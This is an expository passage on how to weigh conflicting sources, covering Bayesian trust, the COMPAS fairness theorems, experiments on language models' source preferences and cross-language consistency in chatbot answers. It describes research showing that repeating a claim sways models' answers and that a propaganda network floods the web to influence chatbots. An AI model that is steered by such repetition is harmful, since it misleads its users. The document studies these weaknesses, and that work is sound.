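Prior trust matters more directly when sources contradict each other. Say that a government statistics office reports that wages rose last year and a trade union reports that they fell. Before reading either report, a reader thinks a rise and a fall equally likely. Assume that each source is as reliable about rises as about falls, and that the two make their mistakes independently. If r₁ is the chance that the office is right about such a question and r₂ is the chance that the union is, the probability that wages rose is

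r₁(1 − r₂) / [r₁(1 − r₂) + (1 − r₁)r₂].

A reader who puts the office's reliability at 0.9 and the union's at 0.6 gets 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. A reader who swaps those two figures gets 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. Both read the same two reports and reasoned correctly. A third reader who tries to stay neutral by trusting both sources equally gets 0.5, but that answer depends just as much on prior trust.

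The reports alone can't show which figures to use, but a long record of reports can show more, even when nobody knows the true answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates from how often the doctors agreed. In a simple version, three sources answer many yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Let a, b and c be the sources' accuracies, on a scale where 1 means always right, 0 means right half the time and −1 means always wrong. The first two sources then agree on a fraction (1 + ab)/2 of the questions.

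Suppose the first and second sources agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. Then ab = 0.48, ac = 0.16 and bc = 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so a is either 0.8 or −0.8. If a is 0.8, the three sources are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. If a is −0.8, they are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, and every answer that looked true is false. Both solutions fit the agreement figures exactly, and collecting more reports of the same kind won't show which is correct.

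The method cannot break this tie itself, so its users usually assume that most sources are right more often than chance, which is a very weak assumption. They can also break the tie by testing a source on questions with known answers. For example, the first source is 729 times as likely to get three such questions right if it is 90% reliable as if it is 10% reliable (0.9³ against 0.1³).

Independence is a riskier assumption, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who copy one another. Suppose the first source is right 90% of the time, the second is right 60% of the time, and the third repeats whatever the second reports. The second and third then agree on every question, and each agrees with the first 58% of the time. With these agreement rates, the same equations give a reliability of 100% for the second and third sources, and only 58% for the first, which is the best of the three. The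 error can still be measured, because checking a sample of the copied claims would show that 40% are false.

### When shared evidence brings opinions together

Differences in prior trust can fade. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, people who start with different opinions and see the same growing body of evidence will eventually make almost the same predictions about what comes next.

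Ruth and Omar, for example, both know that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Ruth is 90% sure that the rate is 60%, and Omar is 10% sure. Each head multiplies their odds on 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, Ruth is 98% sure and Omar is 36% sure. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, both are more than 99% sure.

The theorem's main condition is that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. If Omar had been certain that the coin wasn't the 60% one, no number of heads would have changed his mind. Both people also have to see the same evidence and update on it by the rules of probability. Newspaper readers don't do this if they each trust only their own side's papers. The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement takes, so historians may run out of documents about a death toll from 1890 long before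 their estimates meet.

The theorem also covers only predictions about the evidence itself. Suppose Ruth is certain the three sources in the earlier example are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and Omar is certain they are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. If their other assumptions mirror each other in the same way, they will expect exactly the same reports but still disagree about the truth of every statement. Checking a few answers directly would show whose assumptions fit better, but this isn't possible for every subject, and it is never possible for questions of value.

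### The COMPAS dispute

The mathematics of fairness became prominent because of COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked whether 7,214 defendants were arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk".

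| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share of those not arrested again who had scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of those arrested again who had scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of those scored as higher risk who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows. Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely to have been scored as higher risk as white defendants who stayed out of trouble. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, emphasised the last row, where a "higher risk" score was about equally reliable for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and hadn't shown racial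 bias.

The dispute looks like one that better data might settle, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the figures in the table constrain one another. If p is a group's base rate, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The program flags 350 of them, and because 70% of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people altogether. The other 150 are among the 500 who won't reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 30%. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend, and the program flags 210 of them and 300 people altogether. The 90 wrong flags fall among the 700 people who won't reoffend, so the false-positive rate is about 13%. Because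 the precision and miss rate are the same in both groups, the different base rates force the false-positive rates to differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They set three fairness conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 40% of the people who score 40% should reoffend in each group. The second is that people who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who won't reoffend should too.

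A few lines of algebra show why the three conflict. Let x be the average score of people who will reoffend and y the average score of those who won't. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

If x is 0.7 in both groups, y is 0.3 where the base rate is 0.5 and about 0.13 where it is 0.3. Both x and y can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of those two cases. The result also applies to scores that human officials assign.

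*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers the base rates and precision but hardly changes the false-positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. More fundamentally, an arrest isn't the same as an offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are wrong, and so is every measure calculated from them.

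### Why a conflict of standards is not an absence of standards

The fairness theorems show that standards of fairness can conflict, but people can still calculate how far a program departs from each one. Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion that almost any set of risk scores is open to natural criticisms on the grounds of bias therefore doesn't prove that bias can't be measured without a neutral standard. Similarly, the cheapest car on the market may not be the fastest, but price and speed are both easy to measure, and a car that is slower and more expensive than another is worse by both standards.

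The theorems help show how much of a disparity is avoidable. With equal precision and equal miss rates, Broward County's base rates would have made the false-positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Northpointe could therefore use the base rates to explain much of the gap but not all of it, and if the base rates had been equal, it could not have used the theorems to excuse any of the gap.

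Chouldechova calculates that bringing the false-positive rate for black defendants the rest of the way down to the white rate, while holding precision at the white level, would have meant missing about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group. That would equalise the error rates, but a "higher risk" label would mean something different depending on the defendant's race.

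The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle which measure is fair. If two defendants are alike because they will behave the same way, they should get the same score, but if they are alike because they have the same score, they should be equally likely to reoffend. Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the statistical measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. Lily Hu replies that a score calibrated for black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people, unless it is perfectly accurate. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether officials care equally about each group. In ProPublica's figures, there were 1.5 false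 positives for every false negative among black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants.

How a score is used gives people reasons to prefer one measure to another. If judges jail those who score as higher risk, false positives put harmless people in jail, and it matters a great deal who those people are. If officials use the same score to offer drug treatment or job training, being flagged may be a benefit, and the people the program misses have more reason to complain. Critics can argue about which measure to prefer, but that is an ethical question that no theorem will settle.

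In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) think developers should keep conflicting measures, because each records something that some people value. They cite work on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several incompatible measures at once. That is encouraging, but somebody has to decide how close a model must come, and a program that flags people still needs a cut-off.

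The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that labels politicians' statements true or false. Suppose half of one party's statements are false and 30% of the other's are. If the chatbot has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 for both parties, it will wrongly label 30% of the first party's true statements as false, compared with 13% of the second's. The first party can fairly complain about this gap, and the second can fairly reply that a "false" label is right equally often for both. If precision rose to 0.95 and the miss rate fell to 0.05, the chatbot would wrongly label 5% of the first party's true statements and about 2% of the second's. Greater accuracy would thus shrink the gap from 17 percentage points to about 3 without anyone having to decide which measure of fairness was right.

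## Experiments on which sources and experts models trust

Researchers can directly test whether a language model embeds assumptions about knowledge by attributing the same statement to different sources. If the model's answer changes, it has a source preference, a tendency to treat a statement as more or less credible because of its source. Researchers don't need to know whether the statement is true, because they are comparing the model's answers with each other. Deciding whether the preference is a fault is harder, since that requires a view about which sources deserve trust.

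### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran the most tightly controlled of these tests. They invented both the facts and the sources, because a model might react to a real newspaper's politics or fame. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to another plausible value. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The sources were government agencies (such as the civil registry of an invented town), newspapers (such as the town's Herald), private individuals, and social media accounts with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

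Thirteen open models, which anyone can download, answered a multiple-choice question about each pair. Models often lean towards an option because of its position, so each pair appeared in both orders. The measure was

source preference = P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to option A. Suppose a model gives 55% to one of two birth dates when neither has a source, and 70% when that date comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media account. Its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs.

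All 13 models favoured a description with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of them favoured both government sources and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and sex had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, although earlier research had found that people tend to consider men more credible.

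The ranking hardly changed when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which most models seldom chose even when they had no information about the sources. It was less stable when the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one in its answers, so asking a model which source it trusts is a poor way to learn which one it favors when answering.

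These results give some support to the strong embedding claim, because a critic can write the rule down and argue with it. Schuster and colleagues do some of this themselves. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but say no ranking of sources is right in every context. Businesses can capture a government agency, and people whom an institution has mistreated may know more about the matter than it does. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

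### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether the number of sources could outweigh their authority. In three arrangements, they set one government agency's answer against a conflicting answer from social media.

| Social media side | Accounts | Copies of the text | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy | 2 | 2 | 34 points |
| Two accounts named above one copy | 2 | 1 | 6 points |
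| One account, with its text printed twice | 1 | 2 | 30 points |

In both arrangements with two copies, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. By Goldman's reasoning about experts, a second independent witness should add some support to a claim, but a second copy of the same witness's statement should add none. The models did nearly the reverse. A full description of their rule would have to include believing whatever appears most often, which hardly anyone would defend. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

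Instructing models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers got better results by training one small model to give the same answers whether or not a passage appeared twice, and also instructing it to consider credibility. In one comparison, this combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept about 73% of the original source preference. The researchers did not need to decide whether government agencies deserve more trust than newspapers, because their standard was the model's own answer without the repetition.

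Propagandists have a reason to exploit this weakness. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that spreads false claims across the web mainly to influence chatbots' answers. A chatbot that searches the web could find the same claim on many of the network's sites and count each one as independent evidence.

### Real newspapers' names

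In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made images of six news articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir repair, and put each article under the names of eight real news outlets. They then asked a model that can read images whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no".

They report the results as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". *The New York Times* averaged 6.32, or about 556 to 1 in favour of "yes". The *National Enquirer*, an American gossip tabloid, averaged −4.59, or about 98 to 1 in favour of "no". So changing the name alone shifted the log-odds by about 11.

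The model ranked the outlets similarly to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order. But with only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the real agreement could be much weaker. The model placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check placed it below.

Liao and Cao looked for where in the network this judgment forms by copying part of the model's internal state from a run with one masthead into a run with another. They did this separately for each of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Copying from the early layers changed almost nothing, but the answer began to shift sharply at layer 19, and they concluded that the judgment forms in layers 19 to 21. A model from another family showed the same pattern at about the same relative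 depth. The ranking also stayed nearly the same in Chinese and Spanish, so the model seems to have learned an association with the outlets themselves and not just with particular wording.

Liao and Cao also varied the evidence in the articles. The strong version cited named people and public records, and the weak version relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The weak version averaged 1.58 under the names of highly rated outlets, or about an 83% chance of "yes". The strong version averaged −1.00 under the names of low-rated outlets, or about 27%. The outlet's name counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence. The model could tell the two versions apart when asked only whether the article cited specific sources.

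They call this a failure because the model relies on the outlet's name over the evidence in front of it. That seems too harsh, since they had asked whether the *source* was trustworthy, and one well-sourced article is weak evidence of an outlet's usual standards. Liao and Cao themselves think most of the preference is warranted and that the problem lies in particular errors, such as the high score for the *Daily Mail*.

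### Journals, shops and rival news stories

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models' preferences among news outlets, among academic journals and conferences, and among online shops. Each model saw pairs of items with the same meaning but different sources and chose the better one. Larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another. Several of the smaller ones hardly distinguished between sources.

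Many of the preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose the paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A single ranking like the one for invented sources therefore describes only part of a model's epistemic baseline.

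Other preferences are hard to justify. Models often treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave the number of years or the founding year. One model chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its social media handle.

Khan and colleagues also gave the models real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but kept the articles the same, the models in many cases chose the same outlet name, though it was now attached to a different article. Someone who saw only which articles a model chose could therefore mistake a preference between publishers for a preference between political opinions.

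Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. In Liao and Cao's experiment, however, a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. It may be easier to ignore the name when rating one article than when choosing among three, but nobody has tested this directly.

It is also unclear where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared near it more often than CNN and the BBC did, but the models ranked Fox News low and the other two high. Two models with the same initial training but different post-training had markedly different preferences, so post-training probably plays a part.

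### Rating agencies as a standard

Researchers need an independent account of which sources are reliable before they can call a model's source preference mistaken. Many use Media Bias/Fact Check or NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, collected the home pages of 2,302 English-language outlets and asked six models to classify each as reliable or unreliable. They got usable answers for 2,286. The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they often misclassified reliable outlets as unreliable. GPT-4o mini did this for 32% of the reliable outlets, and Llama 4 Maverick for 35%. These errors affected right-leaning outlets most.

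The errors have a consistent direction, so they are a bias relative to NewsGuard's ratings. Loru and colleagues attribute this bias to training text in which extremist language and misinformation often occur together, which may lead models to confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites. American conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of rating right-leaning outlets too harshly. If they are right, the models' error is larger than it looks, because the models rate these outlets even more harshly than NewsGuard does. The error would be smaller than it looks only if NewsGuard rated right-leaning outlets too generously.

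The models also relied heavily on what they had already learned about an outlet. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 when it had the home page and 0.78 when it had only the web address. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77. Relying on prior knowledge is reasonable for famous outlets but not for obscure ones. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information. The later version of the audit, which covers nine models, found only moderate agreement between the models' ratings and those of human experts.

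According to *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility score combines factual accuracy with political bias, traffic and longevity. A new outlet could therefore score lower than an older one that makes just as many mistakes.

Raters also contradict one another. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) compares ratings of outlets' politics by two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.8, but three outlets (the Daily Signal, Mic and Newsmax) are right of centre in the AllSides data and left in the Ad Fontes data. Newsmax is a conservative channel and Mic was described as progressive in 2018, so the Ad Fontes data appear to be wrong about Newsmax and the AllSides data about Mic. People can find such errors without first agreeing on a perfect rater.

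Ordinary readers would be a very different standard. Loru and colleagues asked 50 Italian speakers to rate Italian news outlets using the same procedure as a group of AI agents. For the 27 outlets that both groups rated, the people's ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Of the outlets that the people considered reliable, the agents classified 77% as unreliable. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compare three models' ratings of 47 outlets with the opinions of experts and of different political camps. Such comparisons can show whose opinions a model's ratings resemble, but not whether those opinions are correct.

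### Scientists and spiritual leaders

Academic titles may have had little effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiments because the questions, such as where an invented company has its headquarters, needed no expertise. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) uses questions from science, law and medicine, and reports that models' susceptibility to an endorsement depends on the endorser's level of expertise. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that advice from human experts influenced models more than advice from other language models, even though the experts' labels were no more informative.

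In these experiments, an answer was no more likely to be right when it was attributed to an authority, so the models' extra deference was a bias relative to accuracy. Deferring to a doctor is still sensible when a model can't work out the answer itself. Outside the laboratory, doctors usually know more about medicine than other people, so the same habit would often improve the answers.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that models lack the knowledge scientists use to decide whom to ignore. Physicists can reject most fringe papers quickly because they have learned from years of contact with colleagues what the field takes seriously, whereas models learn from text. This worry is plausible for obscure papers that nobody has bothered to refute. It is weaker for famous disputes, such as whether vaccines cause autism, because models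 can learn from the many rebuttals scientists have published.

Evidence about traditional authority is scarce. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compares models with adults in 24 countries. The adults gave more credence to obscure New Age statements from a scientist than to those from a spiritual leader. The models favoured the spiritual leader, except when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. In a second experiment, the adults became less confident about religious beliefs when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". Models playing those adults stayed as confident about religious beliefs, but their confidence in scientific beliefs fell more than the adults' did.

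The models seem to trust each kind of authority on its own subjects, and to divide those subjects more sharply than people do, so they don't simply favour science over every other authority. But a spiritual leader who makes New Age statements is very different from an Indigenous elder who knows where a river floods, and none of these experiments compares knowledge like the elder's with a scientific agency's report. The ranking for invented sources suggests that models would favour the agency, but Khan and colleagues' results show that rankings can change with the subject.

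### When reputation is good evidence

It is reasonable to trust a careful newspaper more than a careless one, sometimes even when the careful paper's story has weaker sourcing. Suppose 95% of the careful paper's stories are accurate and 50% of the careless paper's are. Suppose also that accurate stories are three times as likely as inaccurate ones to cite named sources, and that inaccurate stories are three times as likely to rely on anonymous ones. The odds that a story in the careful paper is accurate start at 19 to 1 and fall to about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, if it relies on anonymous sources. A story in the careless paper starts at even odds and rises to 3 to 1, or 75%, if it cites named sources.

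A newspaper's name should stop mattering once readers can check the story themselves. For example, if two newspapers print the same court judgment in full, anyone can read what the judge decided. Loi made the same point about mathematical proofs.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give too much weight to a source when they have other information. Twelve models acted as agents that searched the web and chose products, hotels or academic papers for a user. The study compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model generally favoured and the better item came from one it generally avoided, the agent picked the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were swapped,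 it picked the worse item 2% of the time.

Some of these preferences could be sensible, because a shop's reputation may reflect things that the list of requirements leaves out, such as how easy it is to return a faulty product. But the preferences weren't obviously about quality. All 12 models favoured Walmart, for example, while only two favoured Target, another large general retailer. The researchers also swapped the web addresses of items that met the same requirements. Depending on the model, agents chose the same product between 19 and 65 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured shop's address.

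Song and colleagues showed that training can produce such a preference. They invented shops with names like Kelto and Varnis and trained three models to choose the better of two products. When one shop sold the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models went on to choose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it sold the better product in half of the examples, they had no preference. A shopper who knew only the shops' names would be right to pick the first shop, but the models also had descriptions of both products, so they were using a generalisation that was no longer useful.

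Missing information explains part of the preference. When a listing didn't give a price, models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying that it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced one model's rate of choosing the favoured shop from 88% to 59%, but another's only from 96% to 94%. The first model seems to have been assuming that the favoured shop was cheaper when no price was given.

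A source's reputation also needs to be for accuracy, which a large circulation doesn't guarantee. *The Sun* and the *Daily Mail* have long been among Britain's best-selling papers, but Liao and Cao counted both as low-credibility outlets. Relying on even accurate reputations can be unfair to new outlets, which can't build a record if agents never show them to anyone. Song and colleagues warn that the problem could grow if developers train later models on the choices of earlier ones.

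### From small open models to leading chatbots

Invented sources let researchers isolate the effect of a label such as "newspaper" or "government agency". But real agencies have track records and interests, and people may trust a government on rainfall but not on police shootings. The experiment with invented facts can't show how a model would handle that difference. It also tested models only in English and didn't let them reason step by step before answering.

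The 13 models in that experiment are small or old by current standards. A leading system might detect that two passages are copies and count them once. Source preferences seem less likely to disappear as models improve. Khan and colleagues and Liao and Cao both found stronger preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them in newer models from two developers. Song and colleagues also tested agents that used recent commercial models, though not the largest. Swapping shop addresses changed the choices of GPT-5.6-Luna by 27 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.7 Flash by 39.

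However, if a commercial chatbot often cites one newspaper, the cause could be the model, the system prompt, the search engine or a licensing agreement with the publisher. Observing the chatbot shows what users get but not which of these is responsible.

### What deployed chatbots cite

The most detailed recent figures come from an audit of partisan websites that look like local newspapers, which NewsGuard analysts published in POLITICO on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one labeled a site it cited as partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in 7 of 24, with the other five chatbots in between. With only 24 answers per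 chatbot, small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

The prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had picked out, so the 48.2% figure doesn't show how often voters would see these sites in ordinary use. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published much more. A chatbot that picked articles at random would therefore cite left-leaning sites more often.

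In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) reported a similar problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 responses, about half of those tested. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, according to Huo, so a company can apparently keep them out of its answers.

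Posing as a local newspaper may help a partisan website get a higher reliability rating from a model. When Loru and colleagues asked models to explain their ratings, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" as a mark of a reliable outlet. Genuine local papers may deserve such ratings, but a partisan group can quickly register a website with a town's name.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines did. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or didn't challenge a question's false premise. A search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information. The chatbots therefore did better despite facing a harder test. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search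 results did.

Whether citing a foreign state-controlled outlet is a flaw depends on what the citation is used for. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts it as one, along with factual errors and clear partisan leanings, and reports that about 90% of answers about the midterm elections had at least one of these flaws. But if a user asks what the Chinese government says about a trade dispute, Chinese state media may be the best source. A reader who disagrees with Forum AI about state media can't use the combined figure, but could still use a separate count of factual errors.

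NewsGuard has a financial interest in showing that people need help judging sources, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. By Antony's test, which requires inquirers to have nothing to gain from a particular result, NewsGuard shouldn't be the only auditor. But people can check its main complaint without accepting its ratings. A local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, found that the group American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. A chatbot could tell users who runs each site and let them decide how far to trust it.

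## Experiments on how answers change with the language of the question

Someone who asks a chatbot a question in Swahili probably expects the same answer as someone who asks in English. Researchers can test whether the answers match by asking the same question in several languages, much as they test for a source preference by changing the name on a statement. When the answers differ, one of them may be wrong, but they may also all be right, or speakers of those languages may disagree about the subject.

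### Why language could make a difference

Models learn from much more text in some languages than in others. According to Meta, English made up 89.7% of the initial training text for Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and no other identified language made up more than 0.17%. Newer models have probably learned from more text in other languages, but developers seldom publish the shares.

The shares don't follow the number of speakers. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the offline strength of 7,613 languages with their presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little presence on the sites that developers draw on, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large one. Khanna and Li also write that about 2,000 languages "with millions of speakers" are effectively invisible online. That can't be right, since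 only about 400 languages have at least one million speakers. Their category includes any language above the median in offline strength and below it online, which is a much lower bar than having millions of speakers.

A second cause is the way models split text into pieces called tokens. Developers build a model's list of tokens by giving the most common strings of letters a token each. A common English word is therefore often one token, while a word in a language with little training text may take several. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies often charge by the token and limit the length of a conversation in tokens, so speakers of some languages pay more and reach the limit sooner. The gap has narrowed since then. When OpenAI introduced a new list in 2024, its sample sentence in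 Gujarati fell from 145 tokens to 33 and the English version from 27 to 24, which reduced the ratio between them from 5.4 to 1.4.

Models may also handle other languages partly through English. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2 translate single words from French into Chinese and read off the most likely next word at each stage of the calculation. In the middle stages this was often the English word, such as "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only near the end. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a more even pattern in a newer model. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal components were active each time, though English still had some advantages. So the shared representations may be closer to English than to other languages without being English. *PolyFact* (2026) lists routing a question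 through English among the existing remedies when a model recalls a fact in one language but not another. If that works, the model has learned the fact but has more trouble retrieving it in the other language.

### The newest scores

Figures on this subject go out of date quickly. Abiri and Towfigh cite a 2025 benchmark on which the best models got about 70% of questions right in English and 40% in Swahili, but those results no longer describe leading models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. Of the three models below, Fable is the strongest and Haiku is the smallest.

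| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

Anthropic's earlier scores for Yoruba ranged from 46% to 79% of the English score, but they came from a different translation of the test and so aren't directly comparable. The new scores leave out up to 1.7% of the questions, so differences of a point or less may mean nothing. The models also ran at their highest effort setting, which many users won't choose. The remaining gap is mostly between expensive and cheap models. A Yoruba speaker gets noticeably worse service than an English speaker from the small model, but hardly worse from the large one.

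The test covers 42 languages out of more than 7,000. Its questions are translated from English, and some depend on knowledge of Western culture. A score of 98.5% in Yoruba therefore shows that, on this test, the model can use almost all the knowledge in Yoruba that it can use in English, but not how much it has learned of what people have written or said only in Yoruba.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide inconsistency, because a model may recognise an answer that it wouldn't have produced. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) had four open models repeatedly answer factual questions in their own words, and found that the answers were "systematically unstable" across languages. Comparing answers across languages can reveal errors without an answer key. If a model dates a person's birth to 1874 in German and 1878 in Bulgarian, at least one answer is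 wrong.

### Questions with more than one right answer

That reasoning fails when the right answer depends on where the user lives. *XLQA* (2025) compared answers to 3,000 questions across languages and classed 2,356 of them as sensitive to place, because the answer in at least one language conflicted with the English one. (The paper gives this as 73.9%, but 2,356 of 3,000 is 78.5%.) A test that used the English answers as its standard would mark many correct answers wrong.

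Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, used such questions to find out which country a model assumes when nobody names one. They wrote 44 questions, such as what the emergency phone number is and when the tax year ends, and had annotators translate them into 12 languages and answer them for 49 places. Then they asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. For each language other than English, they calculated

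US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share of local answers that happen to match the American one.

The second term is subtracted because countries often share an answer. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so an answer of "21" in Indonesian doesn't necessarily reflect an assumption that the user is American. On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of the responses and matched 26% of the local answers, which gives a bias of 24 percentage points. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

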